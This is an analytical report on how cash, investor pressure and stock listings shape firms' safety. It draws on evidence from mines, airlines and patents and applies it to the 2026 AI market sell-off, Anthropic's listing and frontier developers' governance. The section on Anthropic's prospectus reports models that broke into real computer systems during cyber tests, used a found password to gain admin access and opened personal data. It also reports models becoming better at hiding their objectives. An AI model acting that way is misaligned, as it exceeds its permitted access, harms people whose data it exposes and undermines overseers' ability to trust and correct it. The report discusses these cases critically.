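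In their model, a higher price changes the number of accidents in three ways:

change in accidents = effect of more output (+) + effect of less training (+) + effect of better equipment (−)

The mine digs more, which is dangerous in itself. Training takes workers away from digging, so each hour of it now costs more in lost sales. But the mine can more easily afford safe equipment.

The two harmful effects were stronger. A 1 percent rise in a metal's price led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. If that relationship holds for large changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11 percent. Injuries rose most among newly hired workers, but also among experienced ones. Routine inspections found 0.13 percent more safety violations for each 1 percent rise in price, so the mines had become less careful as well as busier.

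Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of money by looking at companies whose mines produce different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it cash to spend at the gold mine without making an hour of digging for gold more valuable. Injuries at such mines fell by about 0.02 percent for each 1 percent rise in the prices of the metals that their sister mines produced. Spare cash therefore improved safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw had found, but when the price of a mine's own metal rose, the harm to safety outweighed the benefit of the extra cash.

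### What a stock market listing changes

Selling shares to the public brings a firm cash but also makes it more exposed to shareholders, and researchers disagree about how this affects safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) reports that coal mines committed many more safety violations after listed firms bought them or their own company went public. But *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reports fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones, and links this to closer attention from regulators and the press. Injuries rose more at listed firms when local newspapers closed. If both results are right, going public improves safety where outsiders are watching but may reduce it elsewhere.

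Going public also changes the research a firm does. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared technology firms that went public with firms that applied but then withdrew. Firms that withdraw may be weaker, so he used chance movements in the Nasdaq. A firm is more likely to stay private if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after it applies, whatever the quality of its research. As a check, he confirmed that Nasdaq movements at other times did not predict a firm's later research.

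Going public reduced other inventors' citations of a firm's patents by about 40 percent over five years, while the number of patents stayed the same. Bernstein concludes that firms had moved towards more conventional projects. The sample was nearly 2,000 companies that applied to go public between 1985 and 2003, according to an account of the study for Stanford's business school (Andrews, 2013). Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave if their firm listed, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48 percent. The fall was larger where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from shareholders. The newly listed firms made up for some of this by buying other companies, which supplied almost a third of their patents.

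*Going Public* (2015) likewise describes newly listed firms as innovating more but producing fewer breakthroughs. *How Does Going Public Affect Employee Satisfaction?* draws on millions of online reviews and finds that employees were less satisfied after a listing, especially those whose work involved regulatory compliance.

### How far AI developers resemble airlines and mines

The mining result probably applies best to AI. Computers that are running safety tests can't also train the next model or serve customers, so testing costs more in lost sales when demand for AI is high. Money does little to lower this cost when chips are scarce. Cash that a parent company earns elsewhere, such as from advertising, is more like the windfall from a sister mine. It would let a developer spend more on safety without making each hour of testing more expensive.

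A shortage of cash should also affect AI developers' safety work, because safety research is slow to pay off and hard to justify to investors. A bust would then do the most harm at developers with heavy debts or little cash, as at the small airlines in Rose's study. But the large airlines may have stayed safe because the FAA held them to a safety standard. Regulators control frontier developers much less tightly, so a large developer that runs short of money may have more freedom to cut back on safety than a large airline had.

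Caskey and Ozel's finding applies directly only to listed companies with analyst forecasts of their quarterly earnings. Privately held developers have targets for revenue or release dates, which may create the same temptation, though none of these studies tested that. The remedies are harder to transfer. Insurance premiums and government contracts restrained managers because each firm had a record of past injuries, but insurers cannot use a record with no catastrophes to set a premium for one.

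For the same reason, the percentages from other industries can't be applied to AI. Rose's data included almost a thousand airline accidents, about 120 of them fatal, and she still considered fatal accidents too rare for precise estimates. Everyday injuries and disasters may also have different causes, so a developer could make its products more reliable while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

Airlines and factories also pay for many of their accidents, because passengers can avoid a dangerous airline and workers can demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. Even so, Savage finds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, which he attributes to market failures. AI developers are more like polluters, in that they could harm people who are neither their customers nor their staff. The UCLA Anderson Review cites a study by Thomas and colleagues (2022) in which American firms released 15 percent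 more toxic substances when their earnings were close to the forecast.

Bernstein studied technology firms, but his evidence is about patents rather than safety. If going public discourages bold, long-term research, it could weaken work on the harder problems of AI safety and also slow the search for dangerous new capabilities. His method measures the effect of going public on firms that a market dip could persuade to stay private, which may not include the largest AI developers.

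Counting published AI incidents would not settle these questions, because a careful developer may find and report more incidents than a careless one. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines might report more of their near misses. A developer that cut its testing after a bust would find fewer faults, so its published record could improve while its models became more dangerous.

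## The AI boom in market and funding data, 2022 to 2026

Records from airlines, factories and mines suggest that how safely a firm operates depends partly on how much cash it has and how much its investors expect of it. AI developers differ widely in both. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares during the worst week for the American stock market in more than 18 months. Two weeks later its main rival, OpenAI, was still struggling to raise $20 billion.

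### Spending on chips and data centres

Wachter and Wachter inferred a jump in AI productivity from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The table compares their actual and forecast figures with Goldman Sachs estimates cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026).

| Year | Spending per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
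| 2022 | $155 billion | the five companies |
| 2024–2026 (average) | $454 billion | the five companies |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1,090 billion | the five companies |
| 2026 (estimate) | $765 billion | AI-related spending |
| 2031 (forecast) | about $1,600 billion | AI-related spending |

The two sets of figures don't form one series, because the first includes things like Amazon's warehouses and the second is a model's estimate for AI alone. Still, the first implies growth of about 48 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, and the second about 16 percent a year from 2026 to 2031. Even optimistic forecasters expected growth to slow. Both forecasts predate the fall in share prices that began in October 2026.

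Much of this money goes to the chip maker Nvidia. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia took in $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres. South Korea, a major producer of memory chips, exported a record $121.64 billion of goods in November 2026, more than double the total a year earlier, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026). Electricity may become the tighter limit. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

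### Private rounds, debt and circular deals

Until 2026, the developers that depend on outside money raised nearly all of it privately. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion over its lifetime by the time it published its prospectus and still had $131 billion, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned. Damodaran put its cash at $114 billion. The difference may come from the date or from what each counted as cash.

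A private valuation is the price a few investors agreed to pay. Nobody can short the shares, so pessimists have even less influence on the price than in a public market.

Debt matters most for "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy AI chips and rent them out. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) traced worries about their financing to a rise in US interest rates in late summer. By November the US government was paying about 5 percent a year on ten-year loans, and neoclouds have to pay more.

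Circular deals connect these companies. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The next month AMD, another chip maker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. The two investments, if made in full, would pay for half of that commitment.

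All these sums were upper limits that depended on later steps, so adding them together would overstate how much money changed hands. But they show how a supplier's share price can come to depend on its customer. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

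The S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and Nvidia's shares all reached records on October 6, 2026. By November 20 the Nasdaq had fallen about 18 percent. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly half before it began to recover.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | −4.4% | −5.5% | −9.3% | voters had backed limits on data centres |
| November 20 | −3.7% | −5.3% | −13.8% | doubts about AI spending and Nvidia's future |
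| December 1 | +0.8% | +1.3% | +2.7% | recovery from the sell-off |
| December 4 (an hour before the close) | −1.5% | −2.4% | −8.1% | OpenAI had missed its revenue targets |

*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the large companies in the Nasdaq-100 index lost about $2.3 trillion in value on November 5. Candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction had just won seats in the midterm elections. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30 percent of the capacity that companies expected to add in the United States in 2028.

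The second large fall, on November 20, had several reported causes. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) mentioned the election results, doubts that AI companies could justify their spending, and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) added fears of tighter limits on chip exports. Huang's return helped the later recovery, and by December 1 the S&P 500 was 5.3 percent below its record.

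Other prices are better evidence of why shares fell on a given day than journalists' explanations, because nobody surveys the sellers. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell on both November 5 and November 20, so rising interest rates did not cause the losses. On November 20 most shares outside technology rose. If investors had been demanding a higher return for risk in general, those shares should have fallen too. It looks more as though investors had become less hopeful about profits from AI, or more worried about AI companies in particular.

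That doesn't fit Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model well, because the fall in the model follows good news. The fall in autumn 2026 followed bad news that construction might slow and that customers might not spend enough. AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that someone who owned the whole index still lost money, but other shares offered some protection.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 and filed the public version on October 26, when share prices had already begun to fall. Investors had earlier expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). The company marketed its shares at $70 to $78. In the end, 980 million shares sold at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026). Anthropic's own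 proceeds may be lower, because existing shareholders could also sell in the offering and keep the money from their sales.

The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) noted that American indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. The shares lost about 9 percent the next day. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported that they fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price. By December 4 they had risen to about $120, 45 percent above the offer price, which raised Anthropic's market value from roughly $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion in ten days.

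Analysts disagreed about what the early fall in Anthropic's share price meant. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called it "the real price discovery", while three brokers remained positive. In *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Terrats (2026) wrote that two weeks of wild swings were the wrong basis for any judgement.

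SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is now also heavily invested in AI. Some of the volatility in its shares may come from the small number on the market, 980 million, which is only about 5 percent of the company. In Hong and colleagues' model of internet shares, a small supply lets the most eager buyers set the price, and the price drops when insiders become free to sell. This can be tested on December 8, when up to 797.6 million more SpaceX shares can reach the market.

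Earlier listings give some reason for caution. Phillips looked at the six largest technology listings from Facebook's in 2012 onward. Six months after their first day of trading, five of the six were below that day's closing price and had done worse than the S&P 500. Only the chip designer Arm had risen. Six companies are too few to predict how another will perform, but the pattern is what one would expect if first-day buyers tend to be the most optimistic.

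### Does Anthropic make a profit?

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing for Anthropic, although at that rate revenue would more than quadruple in a year. The company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 11 percent, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion before interest, tax and the items the adjustment excludes.

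Yet Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, even though it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that investors could exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion with a note that its owner can exchange for 1 percent of the company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the note is worth $4 billion, and the company records a $3 billion loss even though it has not paid out any money. But its existing shareholders own less of it than if it had waited to sell shares at the higher price.

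Tangermann described Anthropic as "nowhere near profitable" and cited a loss of $42 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter exceeded all the operating losses in Anthropic's history. Less than a third of the $42 billion can therefore have come from running the business. Much of the loss arose because the boom raised the value of shares Anthropic had promised.

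Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to worry. The company has agreed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, roughly twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Shareholders also have limited power to change the company's plans, because the founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI has about as much cash as Anthropic had before its listing, and similar commitments, but it makes large losses. Its third-quarter figures come from Bloomberg, as reported in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). The figures for its valuation and commitments come from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

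| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2.2 trillion on December 4 | $1.25 trillion in recent private funding |
| Cash | $131 billion before the listing | about $130 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 45% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11% | −109% |
| Computing commitments | about $800 billion | about $750 billion |

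OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November its annualised revenue, an informal measure that projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Forlini also reported that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate its reserves would last almost three years.

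The commitments are a much larger burden because they run only to the end of the decade. OpenAI's cash plus four years of revenue at the present rate would come to $330 billion. That is less than half of what it has promised to spend on computing power, even if it spent nothing on staff, electricity or anything else. OpenAI therefore needs to resume rapid growth, raise far more capital or renegotiate. It says it is in the early stages of realising AI's economic potential, and its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter.

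Google and Meta are hard to compare on these measures because they don't report AI development as a separate business. They can fund it from advertising profits, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. They are also among the five companies with fast-growing capital expenditure, so those profits have to cover a lot of spending.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Its shares rose nearly 50 percent in three days but were below the offer price a month later. It is difficult to say how much of the company's value comes from AI because it also has a rocket business. SpaceX and Anthropic have shown that investors will supply more money in one day than American companies typically raised over years in earlier booms, though OpenAI's experience suggests that investors are selective.

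### Who lost access to capital

The neoclouds suffered most. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell by half or more between October 6 and November 5. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high, which usually means new loans would be expensive too. Reuters said smaller firms were already limited in how much they could raise. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects by Nebius and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale.

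On the same day, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4 percent. CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* (2026) reported sharp gains for Alphabet on November 30. Anthropic had raised a record sum during the sell-off.

OpenAI could not quickly fill its $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it was asking for. The cause is unclear because its sales had stalled, so investors might have hesitated even in a calm market.

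News of OpenAI's missed targets hurt the company's suppliers and backers more than its competitor Anthropic. On December 4, Nvidia fell by about 8 percent and CoreWeave by 12 percent, while Anthropic's shares hardly moved. The Japanese investment company SoftBank, an early backer of OpenAI, went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss within one day in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If OpenAI's customers are moving to Anthropic, OpenAI's trouble is partly Anthropic's gain, but chip makers and cloud companies need total spending to grow.

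The autumn of 2026 looks like the beginning of a bust for the neoclouds, since their valuations fell and they had more trouble raising money, but it was not yet a bust for frontier developers. Two months is too short a time to tell whether only the weaker companies will cut spending, and OpenAI had enough cash to carry on regardless. The shock was also partly about AI's prospects, so even if companies cut spending later, that would not prove share prices were the cause.

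Developers with plenty of cash may still be affected through their suppliers. For example, if a neocloud fails to finance a data centre, developers can't rent capacity there.

### What the money buys

More capital doesn't turn directly into more capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

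If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent (round numbers chosen for illustration), a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $83 million. That is about a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments, so most of the computing power must be for other purposes, such as answering customers' requests and running experiments.

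Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible. A developer with a good idea can train a strong model for relatively little money, but researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and each test uses computing power. A loss of funding would therefore slow the search for better methods, but developers would keep the ones they already have.

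This weakens the link between a developer's budget and its place in the race. If algorithms matter most, a well-staffed developer could stay near the frontier after a bust with a fraction of its former spending, though it would find it harder to serve enough customers to pay for the next round of research.

### Testing for a bubble layer by layer

Wang and Chen argue that asking whether "AI" is a bubble lumps together businesses with very different finances. They divide the industry into layers, including chips, cloud computing, data centres, developers of large models, and companies that build applications on those models. They propose combining several tests for each layer because every test misses something.

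Their first step is to work out how much a company depends on AI. They then estimate what it is worth from its expected profits and compare that with its market price:

excess = log(market price) − log(estimated value)

If a share costs $150 and the model values it at $100, the excess is 0.41. The excess would be zero if the price matched the estimate. A large excess may mean that investors are paying too much, or that the model has left out something valuable. Economists call this the joint-test problem, because every test of a price also tests the model used to estimate the value.

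Other tests need only the price record. In the simplest version, a researcher estimates ρ in the equation

this month's price = a + ρ × last month's price + random change

When ρ is above 1, each increase tends to lead to a larger one, and the price grows explosively. Estimating ρ over many overlapping periods shows roughly when an explosive phase began and ended. A related method tests for growth that keeps accelerating, with increasingly frequent swings. Neither method can show whether such a fast rise was justified.

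Wang and Chen would also measure hype and how many new shares companies are selling, then check whether capital expenditure is likely to pay for itself. They mostly describe how researchers could run these tests, and they base their own verdict on a review of published evidence. As of May 2026 they saw "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They considered the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure well supported by actual revenue and high margins. They saw fragility in highly valued private developers of large models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

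Events in the autumn matched only part of that verdict. Neoclouds and OpenAI did run into trouble. But Nvidia, whose revenue was the best evidence of solid support, lost almost half its value, while Anthropic, a private developer until November, ended the period well above its offer price. Nvidia had problems of its own, so these events aren't a clean test of the verdict. Its revenue is also less independent than it looks, because its data-centre sales are spending that customers in other layers hope to earn back.

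### Are AI companies overvalued?

The case that they are starts with how much the new equipment must earn. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that the five large companies will have about $1,670 billion of AI capital by the end of 2027, and that a quarter of it will wear out each year. After paying for electricity and staff, the owners would need about $418 billion a year just to replace what wears out, and $585 billion to earn a 10 percent return as well. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $117 billion a year in late 2026. Cloud companies have other customers, and AI also improves their own products, but $117 billion is far below what the owners would need.

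But revenue may be growing quickly enough to close such a gap. If the two developers' combined revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, it would pass $585 billion in just over a year. Unlike many internet companies in 2000, Anthropic has large sales and, on its adjusted measure, a profit. Wang and Chen also cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lead to lower returns on average. Prices can therefore be fair even when the chance of a crash is high.

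Both cases depend on how long fast growth lasts, and OpenAI's two flat months show that it can stop abruptly. The evidence for overvaluation seems strongest for companies that have borrowed to build data centres without secure customers. They need growth soon because their debt payments fall due whether or not it arrives.

A high share price may reflect high expected growth or high uncertainty about growth, and market data can't show which without a model. At a required return of 10 percent, the constant-growth formula values a share at 50 times next year's payment if investors are certain that payments will grow by 8 percent a year. It gives about the same value if they think growth rates of 5.3 and 8.7 percent are equally likely, although average expected growth is then only 7 percent.

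Volatility helps researchers gauge uncertainty, since prices should swing more when investors are unsure. But a researcher needs a model to estimate how much more, and has to assume a discount rate and a date when competition will end exceptional profits. Disagreement among investors can also cause such swings. On December 4, such a calculation for Anthropic would have used eleven days of trading data.

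## What frontier developers have disclosed and done

In 2026 Anthropic lost a $200 million military contract because it would not drop two restrictions on how the armed forces used its models, and OpenAI cancelled a new model that fell short in safety tests. Such decisions are easier for companies with plenty of money. But in the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Market data can't show how capital affects such choices, so the evidence has to come from what developers have written and done.

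### What Anthropic told its investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus list risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also discloses that four of its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

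The passages on competition are more relevant to how capital affects safety. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It adds that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that some have become better at hiding their objectives. Its ability to measure alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) may therefore decline.

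Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He finds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in its "Pacing the Frontier" proposal for slowing down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic did not promise its shareholders that it would slow down if its rivals didn't.

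The prospectus also describes how Anthropic's safety positions can hurt its business. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, to look like a normal company.

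The weight these statements deserve is debatable. The State of AI, a news site, argues that warnings about extinction used to bring Anthropic publicity at little risk, whereas a company can be liable for what it tells investors. That is true, but companies are liable mainly for omitting risks, so lawyers have good reason to list a risk even when managers think it remote. A warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely managers think the risk is. The refusal to promise a slowdown is more informative, because such a promise would have pleased some of Anthropic's supporters and staff.

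Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. He argues that the prospectus for investors came out of the railway manias, and that AI needs a second one for the public. Anthropic supports his case when it warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, so much of the remaining loss would fall on people with no dealings with the company.

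### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these interests allows directors to put safety before profit but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, which excludes most of the people a catastrophe would harm.

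Control is divided among several groups, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains.

| Group | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters | the special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | no authority over daily management or strategy |
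| Employees | votes on a few specified matters | no say in most decisions |
| Public shareholders | up to 49.9% of the votes | normally can't change an outcome |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | a share of the profits | almost no votes on their main class of shares |

Ordinary shareholders have no formal way to make Anthropic release a model that its managers want to hold back. They can't outvote the founders, and the company can sell more shares without weakening the founders' majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders can together elect every director, so other shareholders can't replace the board either.

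The founders also have less to gain from a higher share price than most people who control a company. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10 percent of Anthropic, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. The founders would then together hold about 2 percent of the company and just over half of the votes. A higher share price would still give them more to donate, so the pledge doesn't entirely remove their incentive to raise it.

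This structure protects managers' decisions from shareholders, so cautious shareholders could not stop managers who wanted to hurry either. However, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes attached to their special share are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. Public investors would therefore have the most influence when the founders disagreed, but only on matters that go to a shareholder vote, which would rarely include the release of a model.

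The Trust is the only body whose members have no financial stake in the outcome. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board for the first time in April 2026. Its four current trustees are a health charity executive, a national security specialist, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The Trust could still appoint directors willing to dismiss the chief executive, which is a powerful threat but a clumsy way to influence one training run.

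A company's share structure does not free it from its commitments to suppliers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, argues that Anthropic's contracts for computing power make a pause expensive. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. The Information, a technology news site, reported a further commitment to Google of $200 billion over five years from 2027, which Reuters could not verify. Together these would cost about $50 billion a year, or three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Mills adds that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. A large cash reserve makes it easier for a company to delay a model, but less so if the company has made long commitments on the strength of that cash.

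Investors' expectations also make it harder for a developer to pause. According to the essay, PitchBook, a data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of at least $345 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation at the time of the calculation. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50 percent a year for four years to reach that level from the third-quarter annualized rate of about $67 billion. If a pause kept revenue flat for one of those years, it would have to grow 73 percent a year in the other three. The founders could ignore the resulting fall in the share price, but the company would raise less from its next sale of shares, and employees paid partly in shares might leave.

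### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX

OpenAI's history shows how quickly a board's formal control can fail. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that governed the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The board said only that Altman had not been candid with it, so the episode does not clearly show financial interests overriding safety concerns. But the directors had the legal power they needed, and they lost because the staff and the main investor could have taken most of the company's value elsewhere.

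Investors' terms later helped to change OpenAI's structure. When SoftBank announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, it said the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint its directors, while Microsoft held about 27 percent.

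OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of capital reshaping a developer's governance, but regulators also shaped the result. Delaware's attorney general accepted the change on the condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A Foundation committee can also stop a release. These terms are stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves.

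Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's legal status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation and suggested it might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic still sold its shares above the price range it had first marketed.

Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement. It is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. xAI was once a benefit corporation too, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status in 2024.

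Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote the people in charge at any of the four developers. This isn't unusual for technology companies, as 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Because all four developers are protected from shareholders, that protection can't explain why one is more careful than another.

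### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. In October 2024, a new version replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. On February 24, 2026, a third version replaced the commitment to pause with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion that same month.

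The essay argues that the promise weakened because the valuation grew. This is plausible, since a company priced for rapid growth has more to lose by stopping. But rivals' models and Anthropic's own also improved between 2023 and 2026, and either improvement could have prompted the same changes. From the start, the policy had also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

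Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The research organisation GovAI largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and considered an honest statement better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it warned that developers who had copied the policy might now drop their own commitments.

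If Kaplan's explanation is right, more capital would not have saved the promise. Anthropic could better afford a pause in February 2026 than at any earlier time, but it lacked confidence that its rivals, which investors were also funding, would stop too. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, similarly described the company's safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quoted Coxon's warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A departing employee may be unusually critical, but Coxon had joined only that year, because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

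The Trust gained some oversight as the promise disappeared. Under a later version of the policy, it can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The essay objects that these powers cover models Anthropic has already built and give nobody outside management the authority to stop it from training the next one.

### What outsiders can measure

No frontier developer publishes its safety budget. No comparable figures exist for safety staff either, because companies don't agree on who counts.

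In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. With ten times as much, the promised amount would have been 2 percent of the total.

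There are only scattered reports on how long developers test their models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. The reduction came as OpenAI was raising far more money, which is some evidence against the idea that more capital makes developers more patient. Some of the reduction may reflect better automated tests, as OpenAI argued, and a short test can be reasonable for a minor update.

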